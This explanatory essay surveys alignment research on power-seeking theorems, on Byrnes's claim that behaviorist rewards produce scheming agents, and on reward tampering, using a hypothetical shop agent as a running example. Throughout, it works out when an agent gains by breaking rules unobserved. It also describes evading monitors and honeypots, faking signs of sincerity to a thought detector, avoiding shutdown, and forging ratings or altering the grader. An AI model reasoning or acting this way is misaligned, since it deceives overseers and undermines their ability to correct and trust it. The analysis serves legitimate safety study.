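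Most reward functions favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can go left to A, or go right and then choose between B and C, and that it stays wherever it ends up. Three different rewards can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways, and going left is best in only the two that give A the highest reward. So if A is shutdown, most reward functions favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which "most" means most of the ways of swapping the same rewards among the states.

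The proof assumes a finite number of situations, which the agent can observe fully, and an agent that acts perfectly. It also assumes a symmetry in the environment, in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. The results that apply most widely assume the agent cares about average reward over the very long run. An agent that cared only about the next reward would have no reason to prefer the path with more options later.

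Even then, the choice that gives the agent the most power isn't always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a place with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a place with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is best for only a third of reward functions. The extra options aren't worth the detour if the agent can get what it wants more directly. The paper's theorems don't prove that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, which it offers only as a conjecture.

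### Do the theorems apply to trained agents?

Trained agents don't act perfectly, and developers don't choose reward functions at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addresses the first problem. It shows that the tendency to seek power doesn't require perfect choices if changing the agent's target, for example by swapping rewards, can redirect its choices towards the larger set of options. The second problem is harder. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make, and that a count of all possible reward functions leaves those choices out.

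Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, had already tackled part of this problem by counting only goals that fit the agent's training. They assume the agent learns a goal that would explain everything it did in training. Many goals would fit, because training provides no evidence about situations the agent never entered. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

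Suppose the agent reaches a new situation in which it can accept shutdown or go to any of *n* places that it can keep revisiting. If its goal makes it accept shutdown, shutdown must have a higher reward than any of those places. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the places gives another goal that fits the training equally well but makes the agent avoid shutdown. Each goal that makes the agent accept shutdown therefore has *n* counterparts that make it avoid shutdown. These make up at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals, or at least 90% when there are nine places.

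A place counts only if the agent's discount factor, γ, is high enough. When γ is 0.9, a place where the agent can stay permanently counts if it is at most 22 steps away.

The shop agent doesn't meet some of the other conditions. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise shutdown could be a way to escape a run of penalties, but the shop agent gets reprimands. The proof also assumes that the agent can't return from the new situation to anything it met in training, but the shop agent still serves customers every day. The most doubtful assumption is that training picks at random among the goals that fit. Training might strongly favour some of those goals, which is close to Thorstad's objection. In a continually learning agent, each new reward also rules out more goals, so the count applies best on the agent's first day outside.

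Thorstad describes an older theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) about an agent that moves resources between regions of a universe. The agent won't leave a region alone if doing so is worth at most *c* to it and taking the region's resources would gain it more than *c* elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since most agents sometimes can and should move resources from one region to another. He also objects that designers could simply make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live. Still, the theorem shows how new options can matter, because an agent might leave a region alone for years while its resources had no better use, and then strip it when a better use appeared.

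In his 2026 paper, Thorstad also distinguishes between finding something useful and pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the case for catastrophe depends on agents that would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to gain power, and that nobody has shown that such agents are likely.

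His comparison depends on values that a brain-like agent might lack, since Byrnes expects its makers to leave out drives such as sympathy. Thorstad also responds to the worry that designers will give AI systems badly chosen goals, arguing that language models already understand morality well. He reports giving one the sole aim of curing cancer quickly and asking whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the search. It refused. In a brain-like agent, however, that understanding would be part of the world model, and the agent would hold back only if its value function also gave the action a low score.

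*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a position between the two sides. It proves that power is a convergent goal in some senses, but also that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. An agent that would be content with nearly any outcome wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that cares about only a few outcomes wants the power to bring those about. We can't always say which situation an agent would choose without knowing which kind it is.

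Tarsney thinks the prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since that would let it bring about almost anything it wanted. It is much weaker in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet life. The shop agent is in a world like ours, surrounded by banks, competitors and police. If its options kept growing, its chance of near-absolute power would rise, and the prediction would become stronger even if the agent's values stayed the same.

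### Three routes to the same behaviour

An agent may keep acquiring money because it plans to use it for a goal it already has, because it has learned to like money, or because it has an innate drive for dominance, meaning it is rewarded for ranking above others. Its bank balance might look the same in all three cases, but the agent would respond differently in each if money became worthless.

If the agent had been seeking money because it planned to spend it, it would stop as soon as it understood that money no longer bought anything. A learned liking for money could persist after that, but it should fade as the agent's purchases failed. An innate drive for dominance would continue as long as being rich put the agent ahead of its competitors, because the reward function would keep rewarding rank. Such a drive could also appear before the agent had ever found money useful.

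An agent can learn to like something it first sought as part of a plan. If it acquires money to gain more options, each success reinforces its estimate of money's worth. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a related argument about training: an agent with bad goals could behave well because it expects supervisors to penalise anything else, and the reward for behaving well would then strengthen those goals. The argument is theoretical, and the outcome would depend on which parts of the agent's reasoning the reward strengthened.

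An agent may seek power even if its designer did not build in a drive for dominance. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith considers the objection that people seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems won't share this history. He replies that power is useful for many goals, whatever the agent's history. He takes seriously a stronger version of the objection, that people can deliberately train systems not to seek power, which evolution did not do with humans, and that this might be fairly easy. People may have several motives for seeking power at once, so studies of those who become rich or powerful are hard to apply to a machine without a drive for dominance.

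The makers could still add something similar by accident. If they rewarded the shop agent for selling more than a rival shop, it could earn that reward by improving its service or by driving the rival out of business. In the training world, where the rival was a fixed sales figure, the agent could only have improved its service.

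## What happens when the agent can avoid being monitored?

In the simulated shop, the overseer saw everything the agent did. In the real shop, she has time to read only some of the records, so the agent can break a rule without being caught. Suppose the rules forbid discounts that she hasn't approved. An unapproved discount pleases the customer, which earns the agent a reward of 10. If the overseer notices, she reprimands the agent, which subtracts 50 from its reward.

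The agent learned in the simulation not to give these discounts, but its behaviour there doesn't show why it avoids them. If it came to dislike breaking rules, it has no more reason to give discounts now than before. If it came to dislike reprimands, it will start giving them once it realises that the overseer isn't looking. Byrnes argues that ordinary training favours the dislike of reprimands.

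### Why the reward leaves the lesson open

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reinforcement learning (RL) reward function behaviorist if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world, and not on what the agent is thinking. He took the name from behaviorism, a school of psychology that concentrated on what animals visibly do. By his account, almost every reward function in the technical literature is behaviorist. For example, a game-playing program earns reward for its score, and chatbot developers often train a second model on examples of good and bad answers to score the chatbot's text. The shop agent's reward function, which counts satisfied customers and reprimands, is behaviorist too.

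A behaviorist penalty for breaking a rule arrives only if somebody detects the violation. Suppose the value function gives one score to breaking a rule, and a further score to breaking it where the overseer can see. Many pairs of scores would fit everything that happened in the simulation. Here are three:

| What the agent has learned | Breaking a rule | Extra if in view | Total for a discount in view | Total for a discount out of view |
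|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking rules is bad | −40 | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Some of each | −20 | −20 | −40 | −20 |
| Being caught is bad | 10 | −50 | −40 | 10 |

Every discount in the simulation was in view and brought a reward of −40 (10 from the customer and −50 from the overseer), as all three rows predict. The rows differ only in what they predict for discounts out of view, and the simulation contained none.

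If each correction changes both scores equally, an agent that starts from zero ends up in the middle row. It is then only half as reluctant to give a discount out of view as its makers might suppose. If it gives one anyway, it gets 10 where it expected −20, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the score for breaking a rule rises to −17. After eleven such discounts, the score is above zero. If the agent also keeps giving discounts in view, and the overseer keeps catching them, its scores settle in the bottom row, where breaking a rule is mildly good in itself and only doing so in view is bad.

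Even with perfect monitoring in the training world, therefore, an agent that keeps learning after it leaves can move from the middle row to the bottom row after a few unnoticed violations. It would stay in the middle row if it stopped learning when it left.

Byrnes expects the agent to reach the bottom row sooner, while it is still in training, because he doubts that anybody could catch every violation there. He calls the result scheming: pretending to be cooperative while secretly looking for opportunities to escape control or do something very harmful. His claim is about what the agent would want, so by his definition an agent that always cooperates because no safe opportunity comes up is still scheming.

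In the comments on the essay, Byrnes compares the agent to a child who gets a thrill from climbing trees and then says, sincerely, that he would like to go to outer space. His parents can easily stop him from taking a rocket, but to stop him from wanting to, they would have to follow him around and keep him from ever climbing anything. Byrnes thinks that small rewards for trivial, unnoticed violations would similarly lead the agent to want to escape human control.

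This is the biggest leap in Byrnes's argument. Value does spread between actions that an agent represents as similar, but the agent may not represent an unapproved discount and an escape from human control as similar. Byrnes also gives a simpler reason to expect the agent to want to escape. A copy of the agent outside human control, with plenty of resources, could help it score higher on almost any reward function. He admits that this reason isn't conclusive, since learning programs often fail to find the highest-scoring strategy.

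### What a broken rule is worth

Monitoring usually falls somewhere between total and absent. Write *q* for the chance that the overseer notices a discount. On average, a discount is then worth

10 − 50*q*

If she notices half the discounts, each one is worth −15, but if she notices one in twenty, each is worth 7.5. The agent gains by breaking the rule whenever she notices fewer than one in five (*q* < 0.2).

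How a drop in *q* affects the agent depends on what the agent stores. Suppose the overseer noticed half the unapproved discounts in the simulation but notices only one in twenty in the real shop. An agent that stores a single estimate for unapproved discounts arrives with a value of about −15, and the move alone doesn't change that estimate. But if the agent gives a few of these discounts while exploring, most go unnoticed and the estimate rises. Nine unnoticed discounts in a row are enough to raise it above zero, and the chance that nine in a row go unnoticed is about 63%.

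Another agent might store the gain of 10 and the penalty of 50 in its value function and the chance of detection in its world model. When it learns that the overseer now checks very little, the expected value of its plan immediately rises from −15 to 7.5. It can start giving discounts without ever having experienced one that went unnoticed. Its value function has not changed, just as learning the capital of Uganda changed none of Byrnes's desires.

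If the overseer later goes back to noticing half the discounts and both agents know it, the planning agent stops discounting immediately. The agent with a single number, which has by then risen to about 7.5, gives about four more discounts on average before that number falls below zero and it stops. The planning agent's behavior changed faster and more completely, but only the other agent's values drifted, so a sudden increase in rule-breaking is poor evidence of value drift.

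A brain-like agent has a world model, so it would often behave like the planning agent. Its makers could raise the penalty, but the penalty has to grow as detection gets rarer. The penalty must exceed 200 if the overseer notices one discount in twenty, and 10,000 if she notices one in a thousand. No penalty is large enough if the agent is certain that nobody will find out. This calculation ignores every reason for obeying a rule except the penalty, so it may be a poor guide to how people behave in field studies of weak enforcement.

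### Can training make the agent care about the rule?

Byrnes argues that punishing the agent when it is caught breaking rules won't reliably make it dislike breaking them. The agent can learn the rules only by sometimes breaking them, and nobody will catch every violation, particularly the subtle ones. Because some violations earn reward, training rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules". Over time, the agent comes to want to follow the rules only when it can't get away with breaking them.

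Byrnes originally put more weight on a further claim, that the agent would slide gradually from minor faults to serious ones, such as from flattery to manipulation, or from omitting a trivial detail to covering its tracks. After a commenter named Rohin criticised the essay, he gave this claim less prominence and acknowledged that it isn't decisive. That concession seems right, because the slide requires the overseers to keep missing violations as they get worse, which is much less likely than missing the first small ones.

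The makers could also use honeypots, staged situations in which the agent seems to have a chance to break a rule unseen, and punish it for trying. This can restrain an agent without changing its values, because an agent that can't tell a test from a real opportunity has reason to avoid both. Byrnes leaves this use out of his argument, though he expects very powerful systems to recognise the tests. He objects to the stronger hope that the punishments would remove the agent's desire to break rules.

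Byrnes's example, added in December 2025, is a prisoner who tries to escape several times. Each time, the guards catch him and punish him harshly. After a later riot, the guards are dead, the front door is open, and a bus outside is about to take the other prisoners to a country that won't send them back. Byrnes thinks the man would obviously get on the bus. If punishment had removed his desire to escape, he would instead sit in the empty prison and wait for the police.

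The man learned from his punishments which attempts fail, but he still thinks a successful escape would be good. Byrnes compares this to buying a bad scone, after which he still believes that good scones exist but inspects the next one more carefully. In the shop, a staged temptation might raise the planning agent's estimate of *q* for discounts of that sort from 0.05 to 0.4. Such a discount would then be worth −10, so the agent would hold back, but its value function would still score an unnoticed discount at 10.

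The prisoner example shows that punishment can leave an existing desire intact. But the prisoner wanted his freedom before his first attempt, and an agent early in its training may not yet want anything comparable. Staged temptations might stop such a desire from forming. Byrnes would presumably repeat his earlier point that the first violations to go unpunished would be too small and varied for anyone to stage a test for each. He recommends staged temptations as a check on whether training has worked, but not as the main way to give the agent good values.

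Another hope is that the agent will learn to follow the rules without exception, because learning programs prefer simple rules. Byrnes points out that MuZero, the game-playing program, can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. A more capable agent could surely learn an exception for violations that nobody notices. A preference for simplicity could decide between two rules that fit the evidence equally well, but after some unnoticed violations, the rule with the exception fits better. Byrnes corrected this part of the essay after the researcher Jeremy Gillen pointed out that it wrongly implied that a system unable to develop complicated preferences could not be dangerous.

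The rule we intend an agent to learn may not be simpler than a rule about not getting caught. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading", both of which require the agent to model what another person believes. He expects the agent to learn the second rule first, because people show their annoyance when they discover that somebody has misled them. If he is right, stopping the agent's learning early would leave it with the second rule instead of the intended one.

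One commenter there doubted that the agent would directly value avoiding detection. The commenter thought a capable agent would more likely pursue some other goal and see that being discovered would get in the way. Byrnes thinks both are possible, just as a runner may avoid stubbing her toe both because it hurts and because she wants to win a marathon. Neither motive would stop the agent from breaking a rule when it was sure nobody would find out.

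### Would a better grader help?

The researcher Paul Christiano has said he is most optimistic about approaches in which the reward function gets smarter along with the agent. Byrnes isn't sure what Christiano has in mind, but guesses that AI assistants would help people catch violations. He concedes that assistants as capable as the agent might keep its values from changing very much. But they would still miss some violations, so the agent would still learn to want what it could get away with. If nobody has solved this problem for the agent, the assistants will be scheming too.

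A commenter replied that the assistants don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. The commenter complained that Byrnes was treating the hostile AI as flawless and the helpful ones as full of weaknesses. The commenter also suggested building trustworthy assistants by starting with an honest human and using each trusted assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes called this a valid counterargument and revised the passage more than once. He kept his conclusion and says he has other reasons for doubting the step-by-step approach.

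Who is right may depend on how finely the agent can distinguish between violations. Suppose the grader catches half of all violations, well above the break-even point of one in five. An agent that assigns a single value to all violations values them at −15 and avoids them. But suppose there are two equally common kinds of violation, and the grader catches 95% of one kind and 5% of the other. An agent that can distinguish them values the first kind at −37.5 and the second at 7.5, so it commits only the second. To deter all violations, the grader doesn't have to catch every one, but it does have to stay above the break-even point for each kind the agent can recognise, which is harder than staying above it on average.

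The makers could instead limit the period that the rewards cover. A commenter pointed out that training reinforces a sneaky plan only if it earns reward within that period, which is currently short. Byrnes answered that people's plans aren't limited in this way, and that his ten-year-old son has a thirty-year career plan. The commenter thought Byrnes should say that scheming might happen, not that it is certain. Byrnes did move a related point to a footnote, where he says that training meant to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones.

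The commenter's wording fits the evidence better. Byrnes plausibly explains which lesson the rewards favour, but nobody has observed a brain-like agent learning it. He doesn't rely on today's language models as evidence, because he thinks most of their ability comes from imitating human text. He also sets aside the lies told by OpenAI's o3 model because they were obvious, and developers know how to train away obvious faults.

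### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes thinks the makers need rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking. Such rewards require some way of reading the agent's thoughts. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), a glossary of his ideas, he also calls them interpretability-based, where interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

Suppose the makers could detect when the agent believes it is cheating the shop's owner, who pays for the discounts, and could penalise that belief by 30. An unapproved discount would then be worth

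10 − 50*q* − 30

This is negative for every value of *q*. Even if the agent is certain the overseer will never find out, it loses 20. It can't escape the penalty by finding somewhere private, because the penalty depends on the agent's own belief about what it is doing.

Making the reward depend on the agent's thoughts isn't enough by itself. A curiosity drive also does this, since what counts as new depends on what the agent already knows, and Byrnes thinks curiosity makes an agent harder to align with its makers' intentions. The detector that reads the agent's thoughts could also be wrong. If it detects the belief only some of the time, the agent receives only part of the penalty on average. When the overseer sees nothing, cheating becomes worthwhile again if the detector works less than a third of the time.

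A commenter on the 2025 essay made this objection in general terms, arguing that an agent that can hide a violation from an overseer might also be able to fake the internal signs of sincerity, and that training would favour doing so. Byrnes partly agreed, noting that his pessimistic argument applies in full to at least some thought-dependent rewards. The commenter still thought thought-dependent rewards would be an improvement.

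### Harming aliens nobody will ever meet

Byrnes's main reason for optimism about such rewards is that people seem to have them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines that an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will slightly annoy one intelligent alien, so far away that nothing there can ever affect Byrnes. In exchange, Omega will permanently protect 100,000 people from HIV. Byrnes presses the button, even though nobody will ever know.

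Omega comes back every day with a worse offer. On the tenth day, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse. Again, nobody would ever know, but Byrnes refuses.

He compares this with a laboratory agent that breaks small rules without anybody noticing, gets rewarded, and moves on to larger ones. Both he and the agent receive steadily worse offers that seem to do them no harm, but only the agent learns to accept them. He argues that his own offers do harm him, because his reward function issues a penalty when he thinks about the aliens suffering, and the displeasure is as real as that of stubbing his toe. The agent's behaviorist reward function penalizes it only if somebody catches it.

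A commenter guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button, but the example requires only that some people would lose by accepting, even in perfect secrecy. How their brains produce that loss is much less certain. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes says that his account of human social instincts needs much more work, especially experimental data such as maps of the brain's wiring.

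He has since changed his mind about what to conclude from the example. He had attributed part of the difference to the pause in learning that, in his view, protects compassion for people who are absent. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he says this wasn't wrong, but that he was mistaken to link paused learning with kindness in general. He now thinks what matters is pointing the reward function at the right thing, which in this case is the belief that the aliens are happy. Pausing by itself produces phobias and aversion to risk, and an agent averse only to the risk of being caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

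The shop agent shows why. If its makers stopped its learning when its scores were those in the bottom row of the table, it would keep valuing unnoticed discounts at 10. If they stopped it at the middle row, it would avoid those discounts, but only because of how its early penalties happened to be divided between two scores. The owner's losses wouldn't matter to it in either case.

Even a reward that depends on the agent's thoughts can reinforce the wrong ones. Byrnes considers giving an agent a drive to win the approval of a particular person, Hugh. Hugh shows approval every time the agent is rewarded, even though the agent may not have been honest every time. The agent would therefore tend to learn to impress Hugh rather than to be the kind of agent he would approve of, and Byrnes expects that it would lie and cheat to do so. The shop example has the same ambiguity, with reprimands in place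 of approval. Byrnes was also undecided for a long time about whether people's good conduct depends on some chance of being caught.

He now hopes to get honesty from a different source. An agent that innately dislikes being confused and enjoys understanding things might come to admire others who do the same, and then take pride in being clear and truthful itself. He thinks something like this happened to him. He also calls the plan convoluted and far from finished.

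*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues for a different standard, under which safe motives need not resemble human ones as long as the AI behaves safely whenever it actually has a chance to go rogue. By that standard, an agent in the middle row could be safe if its reluctance held every time it had such a chance. The essay acknowledges that this leaves some standard worries unanswered, including that an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its other motives don't rule out. The standard also becomes harder to meet as an agent's options grow, because each new way of acting unobserved adds situations in which its reluctance has to hold.

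## What happens when the agent can influence its own reward?

In the simulated shop, the agent could raise its reward only by pleasing customers and avoiding reprimands. In the real shop, customers rate their orders, a database stores the ratings, and a program called the grader turns them into reward. The customers, the database and the grader are all part of the world the agent now acts in. Reward tampering means changing this process instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In the most direct case, which researchers often call wireheading, the agent gives itself reward and does nothing else to earn it.

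### Three places to interfere

The agent could influence the people who give feedback, for example by pestering customers until they leave five stars. It could tamper with the feedback records by writing ratings itself or deleting complaints. Or it could alter the grader so that it issues a reward of 10 whatever happens.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function, such as by altering the grader, from tampering with the information it receives, such as by forging ratings. Pestering a customer can tamper with the information if her rating goes straight into the grader, or with the function if her rating helps to train the grader. They don't count every undeserved reward as tampering. An agent that earns a good rating by giving an unapproved discount exploits the reward function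 without interfering with it, because the customer really is pleased.

When the reward comes from people, it is hard to say which ways of influencing them count as tampering, because pleasing customers is the agent's job. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, which would be tampering if the algorithms' task is to provide useful content. Byrnes gives a more violent example in the tenth essay of his series, *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026). If somebody presses a reward button whenever the agent does what she intended, the result could be an agent that tortures her unless she presses it.

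A training world usually closes all three routes. Simulated customers follow fixed rules, so pestering them achieves nothing, and the database and grader run outside the simulation, where the agent's actions can't reach them. This barrier can fail. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run any code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues attribute the general problem to agents acting in the same environment that computes their reward. The shop agent is in that position once it has an account on the shop's server, although it may use the account for months before it finds out what the grader is.

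### Does a learner come to want reward?

Researchers disagree about whether a capable learner would want to influence its own reward. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving an agent a "delusion box", a device for altering what its own senses report, and argued that an agent built to maximise reward would use it. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued for a similar conclusion in 2022. They reasoned that an agent that has always seen good outcomes and high reward signals together can't tell which of the two it is supposed to bring about. If it would lose little by testing, it has reason to interfere with the signal, and it would find that reward follows the signal rather than the outcome.

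Alex Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorems, disagrees in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward strengthens whatever in the learner led to it, which need not be a desire for reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza would meet this definition only if it reliably chose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

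Turner later added a note saying the essay applies only to model-free policy gradient methods, which make rewarded behaviour more likely without building a model of the world. Critics reply that even these methods could produce a network that plans internally. The question thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is.

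Turner's argument doesn't cover a brain-like agent, because such an agent plans with a world model, but Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares the updating of desires to a "little demon" that keeps editing what a planner wants. The planner pursues whatever it desires at the moment, so Byrnes thinks that a robot whose owner rewards it by remote control may or may not want to grab the remote, though he still considers the remote a bad idea.

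Researchers who study natural agents face the same split. In slides for a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx gives two requirements for whatever plays the role of reward in people. It should be simple enough to come from innate signals that drive learning, and it should also be something people ultimately try to achieve, but a single thing may not be able to meet both requirements.

For the shop agent, the answer depends on which of several possible values it brought from training. Suppose good service pays 6 and any successful tampering pays 10. An agent's estimate of each plan then depends on what it has learned to want:

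| Plan | Wants satisfied customers | Wants good ratings on file | Wants reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve customers well | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Pester customers for good ratings | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Forge ratings | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Alter the grader | 0 | 0 | 10 |

As with the unapproved discounts, the simulation couldn't distinguish these agents because it offered only the first plan. Byrnes adds in *The technical alignment problem* that the value "I like it when there is reward" fits any history of rewards perfectly, though this fit doesn't show that training would select it.

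### Two ways to judge a plan

Everitt and colleagues turn the difference between the first and last columns into a matter of design. Write *S*ₜ for the state of the world at time *t*, Θₜ for the grader's settings at that time, and *k* for the moment when the agent chooses. An agent that predicts future reward picks the plan with the highest total of

*R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ)

while an agent that judges by its present reward function picks the plan with the highest total of

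*R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ)

The two agents differ only in which grader they use to score a plan. The first uses the grader as it will be after the plan (Θₜ). Altering the grader then scores 10 and useful work scores 6, so the agent alters the grader. The second uses the grader as it is now (Θₖ). With that grader, tampering scores 0 because nobody would have received an order, so the agent does the useful work, even if it knows that tampering would bring a reward of 10.

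To generalise this, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward, though such a path doesn't establish that the agent has the motive. In the first design, a path runs from the action through the grader's new settings to the reward. In the second, the settings that affect the reward were in place before the agent acted, so no such path runs through them. If the diagram is right, the agent has no motive to influence those settings, however capable it becomes.

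The second design does not by itself remove the motive to forge ratings. If the present grader reads the ratings file, it will give a file full of forged ratings a 10. The agent would have to apply the grader to its best estimate of what happened to the customers, rather than to what the file will contain. An earlier report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), listed wireheading and delusion boxes as separate sources of misalignment. Everitt and colleagues show that two design principles together can remove both motives.

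The brain-like agent Byrnes describes can't simply adopt this design, because it can't apply its reward function to imagined futures. It judges them with its value function instead, so its protection depends on what it has learned. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI*, Byrnes imagines somebody who loves the moon and hears that a villain wants to blow it up. She wouldn't make herself believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to her ceiling, because she would judge that option by her present values, and it wouldn't protect the moon.

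A commenter objected that people fail at this all the time, citing bodybuilders who inject an oil called synthol to look muscular. The commenter's larger point was that judging options by present values also preserves mistakes. Someone who already mistakes the paper circle for the moon will defend the paper circle. In the table, the agent that wants good ratings on file gives forgery a 10 because it judges forgery by its present values.

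Continual learning adds another difficulty, which Byrnes calls a Catch-22. If the value function learned to predict reward perfectly, the agent would rate tampering very highly. If it doesn't, the agent's desires won't match its reward function, which its makers usually want to prevent. Byrnes concludes that accuracy is the wrong standard, because an update that makes the agent rate tampering more highly is bad even when it improves the agent's predictions. Someone needs to find a way to block such updates.

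### What one accident does

Suppose the agent that assigns tampering a value of 0 accidentally overwrites the grader's settings while clearing old files from the server. Its next reward is 10. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the update raises the stored value of tampering from 0 to 1, even though the agent had no wish to tamper.

As with the warehouse lock, whether the drift continues depends on how the agent explores. An agent that always picks the plan with the highest value would need nine such accidents before it tampered on purpose. But under the softmax rule, with *T* at 2, a single accident raises the chance that the agent picks tampering from 4.7% to 7.6%, and each success makes the next more likely. On average, the ninth success comes about 44 decisions after the first, compared with 169 if the chance had stayed at 4.7%.

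All this assumes that somebody repairs the grader each time. If nobody does, the grader gives 10 for everything, and the agent's values change without any further tampering. Suppose it values work at 6 and idling at 0. After 20 tries of each, it values work at 9.51 and idling at 8.78. The gap between them, which was the agent's whole reason to work, has shrunk from 6 to 0.73. The agent has become nearly indifferent to what it does, rather than coming to love tampering.

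The accident could also teach the agent to want reward for its own sake. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes calls this a weak wireheading drive if the agent wants more reward when other things are equal, and a strong one if it wants nothing else. He expects something like the weak kind, which is roughly how most people feel about pleasure. Even the weak kind may never form in ordinary life, because credit tends to go to whatever the learner had in mind just before the reward signal arrived, rather than to the signal itself. The learner may also be biased towards crediting simple sights and sounds over abstract ideas, though Byrnes says he is confused about how that works.

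His other reason is that the first good predictor of a reward tends to keep the credit. A child learns that sweets predict a certain pleasure. When she later learns that signals in her brain predict it too, she doesn't start to crave the signals, because the sweets already predict the pleasure and leave no prediction error to learn from.

Tampering removes that protection. In the training world, satisfied customers always accounted for the reward. In the accident, the agent got 10 without a satisfied customer, so its prediction was off by 10 and it had only the reward signal to credit. Suppose the agent now scores satisfied customers at 6 and the reward signal at 1. If it keeps both in mind when it returns to ordinary work, it expects 7 and gets 6, so both scores fall equally, to 5.5 and 0.5. The new desire stops shrinking at half its original strength because the agent's predictions are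 correct again.

Half a point is a weak drive that would decide only close choices, so it would matter more in an agent that often faced close choices near the server. Byrnes points out that an agent that wants to keep its reward high would foresee people shutting it down and repairing the fault, and might look for a way to prevent this. As a precaution, he suggests finding the concept of reward in the agent's world model and fixing its desirability at neutral, but nobody yet knows how.

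### Electrodes and drugs

Animals have done something close to altering the grader. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with an electrode in a particular part of the brain worked to switch on the current. Everitt and colleagues recount that the rats soon became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep. Doctors have seen similar effects in a few patients with brain electrodes.

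The current bypassed the rats' innate rules about food and rest and delivered something like reward directly. This is good evidence that direct reward can overpower a learner's other values once the learner has experienced it. It is much weaker evidence that an agent would behave like Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's, which works out in advance that controlling the signal would bring it more reward, because nobody supposes that the rats understood what the electrode did, or that a rat without one would have looked for one.

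Drugs are a closer comparison, because people know about them beforehand. Byrnes says he has never taken cocaine and is sure it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels almost nothing when he imagines taking it. People get addicted by using cocaine, not by reading about it. His explanation is that the value function learns a great deal from first-hand experience and very little from hearsay, as with the thirsty rats that had to taste the sugar water. On this account, a brain-like agent could know exactly how much reward it would get from tampering and still be indifferent to tampering until the first time it happened.

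Some people go further and avoid a drug they expect to enjoy, because they also expect that they would end up wanting it more than their work or their children. They judge that future by what they want now, and it looks terrible. They reason like the agent that uses Θₖ, but they also predict changes in their own desires. The shop agent could reason the same way and decide to stay away from the server.

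Plenty of people foresee addiction and take the drug anyway, because they are in pain, their friends are taking it, or they think they will be the exception. Foresight helps only if the agent thinks of its changed future at the right moment and rates that future badly enough to refuse. People may also be deterred by a doctor's warning or by knowing that their relatives would be ashamed of them, but a machine without social drives would have no counterpart to the shame.

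### Other things near the reward

A learner might pursue reward, or something else, because training favours learners that do. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) uses the term "fitness-seekers" for AI systems that want to be selected, or want something that leads closely to being selected. Its argument covers idealised cases of systems that developers train with reinforcement learning and then deploy, as they do with language models.

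A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high total for the stretch of work that shares a reward, such as one day in the shop. A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the sum that will reinforce its present action:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

An agent that maximizes discounted reward, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, would take a reward of 5 now over a reward of 6 two steps later, which it discounts to 4.86. An agent that wanted the highest undiscounted total for the day would wait. Redwood Research expects the two agents to behave alike when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models. An influence seeker wants to keep shaping what the deployed system does, and will give up reward to do so.

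Redwood Research finds these goals plausible because each is simple and applies in every situation. A schemer also seeks selection, but as a means to some long-term goal, so it must also reason about when to stop cooperating. Training never uses that extra reasoning, so it might fade. Training might still produce something other than a fitness-seeker, such as a patchwork of narrower motives or the motives the developers wanted.

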